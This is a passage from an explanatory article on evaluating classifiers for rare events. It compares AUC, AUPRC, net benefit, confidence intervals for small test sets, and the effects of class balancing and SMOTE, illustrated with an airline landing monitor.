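Their second theorem is about correcting single mistakes, where a mistake is a harmless case ranked directly above a dangerous one. The list of nine approaches has two mistakes, at positions 3–4 and 6–7. Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Average precision rises from 0.83 to 0.89 if the builder corrects the upper mistake, but only to 0.85 if they correct the lower one.

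McDermott and colleagues state this preference for the upper mistake as a rule for all rankings, which is slightly too strong. One counterexample is a list with nine harmless cases at the top, then ten dangerous ones, then one harmless and one dangerous. Correcting the lower mistake adds more than twice as much average precision as correcting the upper one. The rule can therefore fail when many false alarms rank at the top of the list, as they often do when the danger is very rare.

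The third theorem is about groups with different prevalences. If a model is well calibrated for one group and positives in that group become increasingly rare, the correction that would raise AUPRC most almost certainly lies entirely within the other group. For an airline, choosing models by AUPRC could therefore improve warnings at a windy airport, where dangerous approaches are common, and neglect warnings at a calm one.

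McDermott and colleagues tested the idea on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they corrected whichever mistake raised AUPRC most, the ranking improved mainly in the 5% group. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the scores slightly 15 times, kept the shuffle with the best AUPRC or AUC, and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUPRC made the ranking in the 1% group worse than at the start, while choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. The groups had only 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group had about one or two positives.

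On four real data sets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew as the prevalences diverged (rank correlation 0.905). This supports the theorem, though the evidence comes from a handful of comparisons with mild differences. Whether the bias does harm depends on the classifier's purpose. An airline that wants to prevent as many bad landings as possible across its network may accept a focus on the windy airport, but a hospital that owes each group of patients the same care could not accept a bias towards the group with the higher prevalence.

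McDermott and colleagues also used language models to help search more than 1.5 million preprints for the claim that AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. They found it in 424 papers, of which 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. Most of the papers therefore cited no source that makes the claim, although this does not show that the claim is false. The papers most often cited Davis and Goadrich (144 times), who preferred the precision–recall *curve* for such data but never said that the *area* under it is the better score.

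They recommend AUC when nobody yet knows how the model will operate, and also when misses do much more harm than false alarms, since the threshold will then be low. They reserve AUPRC for cases such as drug discovery, where a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. A cockpit warning fits neither description well. A miss can be catastrophic, but at a prevalence of 0.1% the threshold still has to be high to keep the crew from getting too many false alarms. The top of the ranking should therefore get most of the weight, as AUPRC's supporters say. But AUPRC's weights depend on the model's own alarm rate and the prevalence in the test set, neither of which reflects what the airline can tolerate.

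### Is AUC misleading or merely incomplete?

Van Calster and colleagues, who are medical statisticians, write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes, and they see no reason to expect it to measure costs as well. They add that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful, whether the event is rare or common.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that AUC is inflated when positives are rare. They simulated three models of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUC stayed the same as positives became rarer, while its AUPRC fell sharply.

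However, easy negatives do inflate AUC, and datasets with rare events often contain many of them. If a builder adds 95 cases so obviously harmless that they rank at the bottom to the list of nine approaches, AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.99, while average precision stays at 0.83. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real antibody data. An airline could inflate AUC this way by accident if it counted every minute of level cruise as a harmless case.

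Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply to a 2023 paper by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on the misuse of AUC in fields such as criminal justice and education. They accept many of its complaints, including that AUC estimates become less certain when classes are imbalanced. But they argue that AUC is useful alongside other measures, that most of the harm comes from relying on a single number, and that another number would do no better alone. They acknowledge that using several scores has a practical limit, since a builder who must pick one model needs a way to rank the candidates, and the scores will seldom all agree on the best one.

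Recent publications still advise against using AUC for rare events. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a general guide, repeats the 2006 argument about the false-alarm rate. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compares scores on card fraud (0.17% positives), the location of proteins in yeast (1.35%) and ozone alerts (2.9%), using 20 combinations of model and oversampling method for each. AUC was high even for weak models. The study recommends the Matthews correlation and F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, partly because their rankings of the models agreed best with those of the other scores. Agreement among scores does not show that they pick the right model, and when events are rare, the Matthews correlation drifts towards a rule that never raises an alarm.

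The study's theory is weaker than its experiments. It says Davis and Goadrich proved that AUPRC is more informative, but they did not. It also attributes high AUC values to comparisons between pairs of negatives, although AUC only compares positives with negatives. It predicts that almost any reasonable classifier will reach 0.90 or more under severe imbalance, yet the five microRNA programs scored between 0.71 and 0.89 with fewer than 1% positives. Nikolopoulos similarly writes that AUC approaches 1 as events become extremely rare. Rarity alone cannot cause that, because the calculation does not use prevalence.

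A narrower version of the criticism still holds, and it is serious. A classifier with a high AUC can still be useless as an alarm, and two classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the thresholds an operator would use.

### Why AUPRC values do not travel

AUPRC has the opposite weakness. Because precision depends on prevalence, the same model gets a different AUPRC on every mix of cases:

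| Share of dangerous approaches | Random ranking | Landing monitor | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

If one paper reports an AUPRC of 0.47 for the landing monitor at a prevalence of 1% and another reports 0.47 for the rival at 0.1%, the rival is clearly better on the same data, even though the reported scores are equal. On a balanced test set, the rival's advantage in AUPRC nearly disappears, so a builder who switches to AUPRC but keeps such a set gains little.

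Dividing the area by the baseline does not help, because the landing monitor would then score 1.9 on the balanced set and about 180 on the fleet's approaches. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it and rescaling the range between the baseline and 1. None of the three removed the effect of prevalence, whose size depends on the shape of each model's curve. A builder who has the underlying recall and false-alarm rates, and not only the published area, can instead redraw every precision–recall curve for one agreed prevalence, as Brabec and colleagues did with their lizard photographs.

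*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a detector for a rare heart-rhythm disorder, uses average precision on one set of data to choose between models. It also reports AUC as a score that does not depend on prevalence.

### Scores for the thresholds that matter

A more direct approach is to set a *false-alarm budget* and report recall within it. At 100 false alarms per 100,000 approaches, the landing monitor's recall is 27% and the rival's is 52%. An airline can understand both numbers without having to interpret a curve. The builder should choose the threshold on the validation set before counting alarms on the test set.

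*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead caps the share of alarms that are false. If the airline requires half of all alarms to be real, the landing monitor can catch about 12% of dangerous approaches and the rival about 46%. This cap protects the crew's trust more directly, but it makes the result depend on prevalence, which a cap on the false-alarm rate does not.

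Any budget is somewhat arbitrary. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimum levels of recall or specificity because the sensible level depends on prevalence and on what the model can achieve. For example, relaxing the budget from 100 false alarms to 999 adds about 31 false alarms for each extra dangerous approach the landing monitor catches, and about 47 for each extra one the rival catches. If the airline would accept up to 40 false alarms per extra catch, it should relax the budget only for the landing monitor. The objection is weaker where the limit is physical, such as the number of alarms that staff have time to check.

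*Partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over the range. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated models both have an AUC of 0.8, but their average recall up to a false-alarm rate of 10% is 45% and 18%. Partial AUC does not change with prevalence, and Baker and colleagues point out that it covers the thresholds around a given one, which is useful because conditions in service will differ somewhat from those in the test.

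A limit that is too high can undo these benefits. Richardson and colleagues use 10%, following the custom in their field, and suggest it for a laboratory that can test 100 out of 100,000 antibodies. But a 10% false-alarm rate would flag roughly 10,000 useless antibodies, so most of the strip is still irrelevant. For the airline, 10% would mean 9,990 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues also reject partial AUC, for the same reasons they reject fixed minimum levels.

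They prefer to state the costs openly. Their main tool, *net benefit*, counts the cases caught and subtracts the false alarms at an agreed exchange rate. If the airline values one catch as much as avoiding w false alarms, the net benefit over 100,000 approaches is

catches − (false alarms)/w.

With w = 50, the landing monitor's original threshold scores 80 − 4,995/50, or about −20, which is worse than having no monitor. The stricter threshold scores about 25. With w = 200, the original threshold does better, scoring 55 against 27. The two thresholds score the same when w is about 93.

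For a model that outputs calibrated probabilities, w also determines the threshold, which is 1/(1 + w). Van Calster and colleagues apply this to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit per woman was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating on everyone. The model's AUC was 0.91, which does not show how the model compares with operating on everyone.

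*Expected cost* uses the same information, but the threshold is chosen to minimize expected cost instead of being derived from w. For ADNEX that threshold was 6% rather than 10%. The model tended to underestimate risk, and this kind of error makes a threshold derived from w unreliable. Both measures depend on prevalence, so a builder with a balanced test set must first reweight the cases to match the prevalence in service.

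It is harder to agree on w. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX that ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Scores meant to avoid this disagreement can still require a similar choice. The airline would have to choose α in the score Nikolopoulos proposes, R/(αF + 1 − α), where R is recall, F is the false-alarm rate and a larger α penalises false alarms more heavily. With α = 0.5, the loud monitor from the earlier example (95% recall, 20% false alarms) scores slightly higher than the quiet one (76% and 1%), but with α = 0.99 the quiet one scores about eight times as high as the loud one.

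The H-measure, which *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* recommends as a supplement, averages the expected loss over a range of exchange rates. Its usual setting gives most weight to rates at which a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad, but missing a bad landing is far worse than a false alarm. Plotting net benefit over the range of w that the people concerned consider reasonable keeps their disagreement about w visible, and if one monitor has the higher net benefit throughout, they do not need to agree on a value.

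## How few dangerous cases a test set holds, and what that leaves uncertain

The calculations so far have mostly treated the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate as known. A builder can only estimate them from a test set, which may contain very few positives when the danger is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the airline has to fly about 20,000 approaches to record 20 dangerous ones.

### An exact interval for recall

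Suppose the monitor catches 17 of those 20, a measured recall of 85%. Another 20 dangerous approaches would probably give a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true recall.

The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every true recall that is reasonably compatible with the result. The lower limit is 62%, because a monitor with that true recall would catch 17 or more of 20 only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 97%, because a monitor with that true recall would catch 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A monitor with 62% recall misses nearly two in five dangerous approaches, and one with 97% recall misses about one in 30.

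If a monitor catches all 20 dangerous cases in a test set, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its recall is only 86%. A monitor with recall R catches all 20 with probability R²⁰, which is about 5% when R is 86%. Showing a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 dangerous cases with no misses, and showing 99% takes 299.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is R ± 1.96√(R(1 − R)/n) for n positives. With 17 of 20 positives caught, it runs from 69% to an impossible 101%, and with 20 of 20 it has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated how often various intervals capture the true value. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true value, the 95% Wald interval often captured it less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. A monitor with a true recall of 95%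 catches all 20 positives in 36% of tests, and each time the Wald interval contains only 100%, so it misses the true value. The exact interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals capture it close to 95% of the time and are slightly narrower than the exact interval.

### How many positives are enough

The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks.

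| Positives in the test set | Exact 95% interval if the monitor catches 90% | One-sided 95% lower bound if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55%–100% | 74% |
| 20 | 68%–99% | 86% |
| 50 | 78%–97% | 94% |
| 100 | 82%–95% | 97% |
| 200 | 85%–94% | 99% |

A builder needs about 140 positives to estimate a recall near 90% to within five percentage points either way (138 to 145 in Anglin's calculations, depending on the type of interval). A recall near 80% takes about 245. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many positives, so estimating a 90% recall to within 2.5 points takes about 550.

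Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest an interval no wider than ten points from end to end, and give a formula for the total number of cases this requires. For recall it is

N = R(1 − R) / (SE² × p),

where p is the prevalence and SE, the standard error, is the desired width divided by 3.92. With R = 0.9 and p = 0.001, the airline needs about 138,000 approaches, more than the 100,000 in the running example.

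The formula is unreliable when recall is close to 100%, because it uses the Wald approximation. In one of Whittle and colleagues' examples, a model predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and its expected recall at a low threshold is 98.8%. The formula gives a sample size of 42 patients, 19 of them positives. But even if the model caught all 19, the exact confidence interval for recall would run from 82% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and expect that checking the model's calibration will usually require more data anyway. In this example, the calibration check requires 408 positives. An older rule of thumb, from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman's *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), is to have at least 100 positives and ideally 200 or more.

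### What zero false alarms can show

If a monitor raises no alarm on n harmless approaches, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is the value of F that solves (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read about operations with a complication rate of zero.

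No false alarms on 500 harmless approaches therefore only shows that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.6%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a monitor with perfect recall could then have a precision as low as 14%, meaning that six in seven alarms would be false. The airline would need the records of about 500,000 flights to build a balanced set with 500 dangerous approaches, and even a flawless result on that set would not rule out a precision this low.

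A small balanced set can show that a monitor is unusable, but it has too few harmless approaches to show that one is usable. If we again assume perfect recall, the monitor must raise no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless approaches to establish a precision of at least 50%, and on about 27,000 to establish at least 90%.

*The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, shows how much can depend on a single case. It considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that gave no false positives among 13,000 people. Taken at face value, this result means the test's precision is 100%, but one false positive would have lowered it to 4.9%.

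### An interval for precision in service

When a test does produce some false alarms, a builder can put an interval around the precision expected in service. Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*, developed such intervals for medical studies that sample sick and healthy people separately, much as a builder does for a balanced set. One way to do the calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio of real alarms to false ones. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, its variance is approximately

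(1 − R)/(n₁R) + (1 − F)/(n₀F).

In the earlier balanced test, the landing monitor caught 80 of 100 dangerous approaches and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 harmless ones. The first term, for the detections, is 0.0025 and the second, for the false alarms, is 0.19, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only five false alarms. Precision in service is 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 3.6%. The interval assumes that the prevalence is known, which is rarely true.

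If a builder instead calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the test set's precision (80 real alarms out of 85), it runs from 87% to 98%. That interval is valid only for a fleet in which half of all approaches are dangerous.

### Windows from one event are not separate events

Many monitors work on continuous recordings, which builders cut into short stretches called *windows*. Cutting each of the airline's 20 dangerous approaches into 30 overlapping windows gives 600 positive windows. If the monitor catches 510 of them, recall is again 85%, but the interval now appears to be only 82% to 88%.

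The narrower interval is an illusion. Windows from one approach share the same aircraft, crew and weather, and overlapping windows share some of the same measurements. If the monitor misses one window, it will probably miss its neighbours too. (Windows from one recording can also end up in both the training set and the test set, which is a separate problem.)

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data of this kind, which Anglin applies to classifiers. Let B be the number of windows per event and ρ the correlation between the monitor's results on windows from the same event. Dividing the number of windows by the *design effect*,

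1 + ρ(B − 1),

gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. The airline's 600 windows are worth about 154 independent cases if ρ is 0.1, 39 if it is 0.5, and 20 if it is 1.

A 95% interval that ignores the correlation can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated test sets of 50 to 200 clusters, each with 100 to 300 observations. When all observations in a cluster were strongly correlated, ordinary 95% intervals for recall contained the true value only 20% to 33% of the time. When the correlation faded with distance in time, as it may between windows of a recording, they contained it 74% to 89% of the time. Intervals that treated each cluster as the independent unit contained it 92% to 95% of the time.

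*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured the effect of overlap on real recordings from wearable motion sensors. Letting neighbouring windows overlap by 75% produced almost four times as many test windows, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which of two models was more accurate. In one data set, with 22 people and 41,938 windows, the models' accuracy differed by 0.07 percentage points. The interval for that difference ran from −0.4 to +0.5 points for the recordings at hand, and from −4.6 to +4.7 points for new people. An airline that wants to know how its monitor will perform on future flights needs the second kind of interval.

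One remedy is to resample whole events. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors, resamples whole papers because a reviewer that catches one error in a paper is more likely to catch the others. It draws papers at random with replacement, recalculates recall, repeats this 5,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, such as papers or people. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the range from the basic version contained the true value less than 90% of the time. With only 20 dangerous approaches, the airline would do better to count approaches and report 17 of 20.

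Counting events requires a rule for when the monitor has caught one. *SzCORE* (2024) is a framework for testing programs that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings. It counts a seizure as caught if an alarm overlaps with it, and reports false alarms per day. It also scores each second separately, but the paper warns that accuracy and specificity are then extremely high and mean little clinically, because most seconds contain no seizure.

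Scoring by the second also gives long events more weight. Suppose a detector catches 80% of seizures that last 118 seconds and 20% of those that last 48 seconds, with equal numbers of each. Its recall is 50% by seizure, but 63% by the second if it flags the whole of every seizure it catches. The durations come from *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025), which reports a competition between 28 algorithms. The median length was 118 seconds for seizures that more than three-quarters of the algorithms caught, and 48 seconds for those that fewer than a quarter caught, including one that none caught.

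### Recall for each kind of event

Overall recall depends on the mix of events, so builders should report recall for each kind, along with the number of events. If the airline's 17 catches consist of all 14 obvious dangerous approaches and three of the six subtle ones, recall on subtle approaches is 50%, with an exact interval from 12% to 88%. Subtle approaches may be a weak point, but the airline needs more examples of them to tell. Splitting the events into many kinds also produces apparent weak points by chance. If recall is really 85% for every kind, and the 20 events fall into five kinds with four events each, there is a 44% chance that the monitor will miss at least half of the events of some kind.

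A test can't measure recall on kinds of event that are absent from its data, and no confidence interval accounts for them. If the 20 dangerous approaches are a random sample, a kind that is absent from them makes up at most about 14% of all dangerous approaches, at 95% confidence. If a missing kind were that common and the monitor missed every case of it, a recall of 85% on the other kinds would become 73% overall. If the airline's records systematically leave that kind out, the sample puts no limit on how common it is.

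### An evaluation that carries the limits through

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, applied many of these ideas in a test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. Language models wrote 2,332 test messages and conversations, of which 1,179 were harmful and 1,153 harmless. Most of the harmless ones, such as a genuine warning from a bank, were designed to resemble harmful ones. Any action the service recommended counted as an alarm.

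For each of six types of harm, Tuzhykov calculated Wilson intervals for recall and the false-alarm rate, then combined the lower limit for recall with the upper limit for the false-alarm rate to get a cautious lower bound on precision. The results below are for English, with 115 to 118 harmless cases per type.

| Type of harm | False-alarm rate (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | Precision bound at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
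|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0% (0–3.2) | 84.9% (77.4–90.2) | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Recruiting money launderers | 1.7% (0.5–6.1) | 94.1% (88.3–97.1) | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 4.3% (1.8–9.6) | 92.5% (86.4–96.0) | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 0% (0–3.2) | 85.5% (78.0–90.7) | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 0% (0–3.2) | 85.6% (78.1–90.8) | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
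| Bullying | 1.7% (0.5–6.1) | 89.1% (82.2–93.5) | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

For three types, the service raised no false alarms, so its measured precision is 100% at any prevalence. But if one message in 100 is harmful, the data are still consistent with four in five alarms being false. When Tuzhykov sent the same messages to the same version of the service again, it flagged one harmless message in the romance-scam set. At 1% prevalence, that single false alarm lowers the calculated precision from 100% to about 50%.

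The bounds are probably pessimistic for ordinary traffic, which contains fewer harmless messages that look harmful. But the intervals may be too narrow, because two of the models wrote their messages in batches of five and Tuzhykov built some harmless cases by editing harmful ones. If results within each batch had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about 18% wider. The study also has a commercial link to the vendor, which engaged the company that commissioned and funded the study. Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

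Across all languages, the service caught 774 of 814 messages from perpetrators (95%) but only 68 of 107 reports from third parties about ongoing harm (64%, with an interval from 54% to 72%). The service has special settings for such reports that might improve that figure, but Tuzhykov did not test them. The gap still matters for a platform that relies on bystanders, and the overall recall does not show it.

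Language models from two families wrote nearly all of the test cases, and recall was 94% on the first family's cases and 90% on the second's. Tuzhykov also included 54 English cases from a third family, 28 of them harmful. The service caught 19 of the 28, or 68%, with an interval from 49% to 82%. The interval for the first family's cases was 91% to 95%, which did not show how much lower recall could be on cases from another family. The study included no messages written by people, so recall on those is unknown.

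## Experiments on balancing the training data

To test the effect of balancing, researchers train one version of a model on the original data and another on balanced data, then run both on the same test cases. The comparison can show whether balancing helps a model distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones or only makes it raise more alarms.

### Four ways to balance

Suppose the airline trains a classifier on 100,000 approaches, 100 of them dangerous. Undersampling keeps the 100 dangerous approaches and 100 randomly chosen harmless ones, which leaves 200 to learn from. Random oversampling redraws dangerous approaches until there are 99,900 of them, so each appears about 999 times.

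SMOTE takes a dangerous approach with measurements x, finds the most similar dangerous approaches (usually five), and picks one of them, x′, at random. The synthetic approach is

x + λ(x′ − x),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If x has a descent rate of 900 feet per minute and gusts of 10 knots, x′ has 1,100 and 20, and λ is 0.5, the new approach has 1,000 and 15.

*Class weights* leave the data unchanged but alter how much each error counts during training. With a weight of 999, an error on one dangerous approach counts as much as the same error on 999 harmless ones. Logistic regression minimises a sum of errors over the training cases, so for that model a weight of 999 has exactly the same effect as including 999 copies of each dangerous approach.

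### What balancing does to a probability

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the measurements of an approach are L times as likely in a dangerous approach as in a harmless one, Bayes' rule gives

odds of danger = L × p/(1 − p),

where p is the prevalence. Random undersampling changes p but not L, because the harmless approaches that remain are a fair sample of them all. On a balanced set p/(1 − p) is 1, so a well-fitted model outputs odds of L. Multiplying by the fleet's own p/(1 − p) gives the odds in service.

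Suppose a model trained on a balanced set gives an approach a 90% probability of danger. The odds are 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio L is 9. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds in service are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, and the probability is about 0.9%. The approach is about nine times as risky as the average one, but more than 99 in 100 such approaches will end safely.

For a model that outputs q after training at any prevalence p₀, the corrected probability is

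qr / (qr + (1 − q)s), where r = p/p₀ and s = (1 − p)/(1 − p₀).

With p₀ = 0.5, r is 0.002 and s is 1.998, the same multipliers that restated the landing monitor's precision.

The correction never changes the order of two cases, so it does not affect AUC. For an ideal learner, balancing is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold. A balanced model's output passes 50% exactly when the probability in service passes 0.1%. If the landing monitor's scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a threshold of 0.5 catches 6 of the 100 dangerous approaches after training at natural prevalence, with about three false alarms. After training on a balanced set, the same threshold catches 89, with roughly 10,700 false alarms.

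Few airlines would want either result. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model suits an operator who would accept 999 false alarms to detect one more event. An airline that would accept only 50 should set the threshold at about 0.02 on the natural-prevalence model, or equivalently at about 0.95 on the balanced model.

### Logistic regression and clinical risk models

Real learners have limited data and might benefit from balancing in ways that changing the threshold cannot match. Much of the recent work on that possibility builds on simulations by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They created 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 measurements per case, and a prevalence of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario they trained logistic regression models 2,000 times, either without balancing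 or with undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, and tested them on 100,000 new cases.

Balancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when positives were rare. In the most difficult scenario, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit a model with 24 measurements, and ordinary logistic regression often did not reach a stable solution.

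Balancing changed the predicted probabilities a great deal. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this by the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. It is zero for a well-calibrated model and negative for one whose probabilities are too high. Under the prevalence correction, the intercept after balancing should be ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −4.6 at a prevalence of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. The medians for balanced models were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7 respectively, so most of the change was the shift in odds that the formula describes. Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data brought almost all of these medians back to about zero.

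Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also tested moving the threshold instead of balancing the data. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on unbalanced data had a recall of about 30% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Either balancing the training data or lowering the threshold to the prevalence of malignancy raised recall to 69% to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 22% to 26%. AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 in every case.

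Simulated data might favor the simpler remedy, and a 20% event rate is not rare. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and every balanced training set had one negative per positive.

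The median change in AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened, rising by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. In a screening model for undiagnosed diabetes, which had a prevalence of 4%, undersampling left AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the 0.038 obtained by giving everyone a probability of 4%.

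SMOTE sometimes worsened the ranking too. In a model of cardiovascular death trained and tested on 5,636 people, SMOTE lowered AUC from 0.73 to 0.62.

The one clear gain came from undersampling, which raised the AUC of a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. The data held 3.7 million readings, about 68,000 of them positive, so undersampling still left plenty of examples for training. But AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, which suggests that the improvement came lower in the ranking, where one would seldom set the alarm threshold for a rare event.

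Andersen and colleagues did not test milder ratios, such as four negatives per positive. A simple variance calculation suggests that these would avoid much of the harm from undersampling. The variance of an estimated difference between two class averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This sum is 2/n₁ with equal numbers and 1.25/n₁ with four negatives per positive. It cannot fall below 1/n₁, however many negatives the builder keeps.

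### Where balancing does help

Balancing the training data raises recall at the default threshold of 0.5. In the simulations with a prevalence of 1%, logistic regression trained on unbalanced data had a median recall of zero at that threshold. A builder who takes over an old system that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" may be unable to change the threshold, and balancing is then a reasonable substitute.

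Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared the two remedies on 73 public data sets. They set aside a fifth of each data set for tuning and another fifth for testing, and repeated every run seven times. The table shows the mean F1 for seven learners. The last three are boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

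| Learner | Original data, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | Original data, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.483 | no probabilities to tune |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

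For the decision tree and the four learners below it in the table, the difference between SMOTE and a tuned threshold is smaller than the variation between runs. Someone who compared only the first two columns would attribute a large improvement to SMOTE, although tuning the threshold alone would have achieved about the same.

SMOTE raised the small neural network's AUC from 0.67 to 0.80, an improvement that changing the decision threshold could not produce. AUC also rose slightly for the decision tree and AdaBoost, but fell from 0.889 to 0.887 for CatBoost. Even after balancing, no other learner matched CatBoost's AUC on the original data, so a builder who is free to choose the learner would do better to change the learner first.

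In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) also found that the effect of balancing depended on the learning algorithm. They ran 18 simulated scenarios with 2,000 data sets each and compared six algorithms. At a prevalence of 2%, every form of balancing improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered that of XGBoost. Two algorithms with built-in undersampling, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, ranked cases less well than plain logistic regression in the scenarios with eight measurements.

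The balancing that produced gains for support vector machines and random forests also worsened their calibration. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the same learner trained on the original data. At a prevalence of 2%, the unbalanced models were unreliable too, because their calibration curves varied widely from one simulated data set to the next. Training on the original data avoids the systematic error that balancing introduces, but it does not make up for a shortage of positives.

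### Repairing the probabilities

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets and showed that undersampling and SMOTE damage the probabilities from tree-based models to very different degrees. Liu measured *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into ten bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of actual positives, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

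| Data set | Negatives per positive | Original data | SMOTE | Undersampling | SMOTE, then recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.050 |
| Credit | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.043 |
| Speech sounds | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.079 | 0.013 |
| Income | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.011 |
| Yeast | 70 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.395 | 0.006 |

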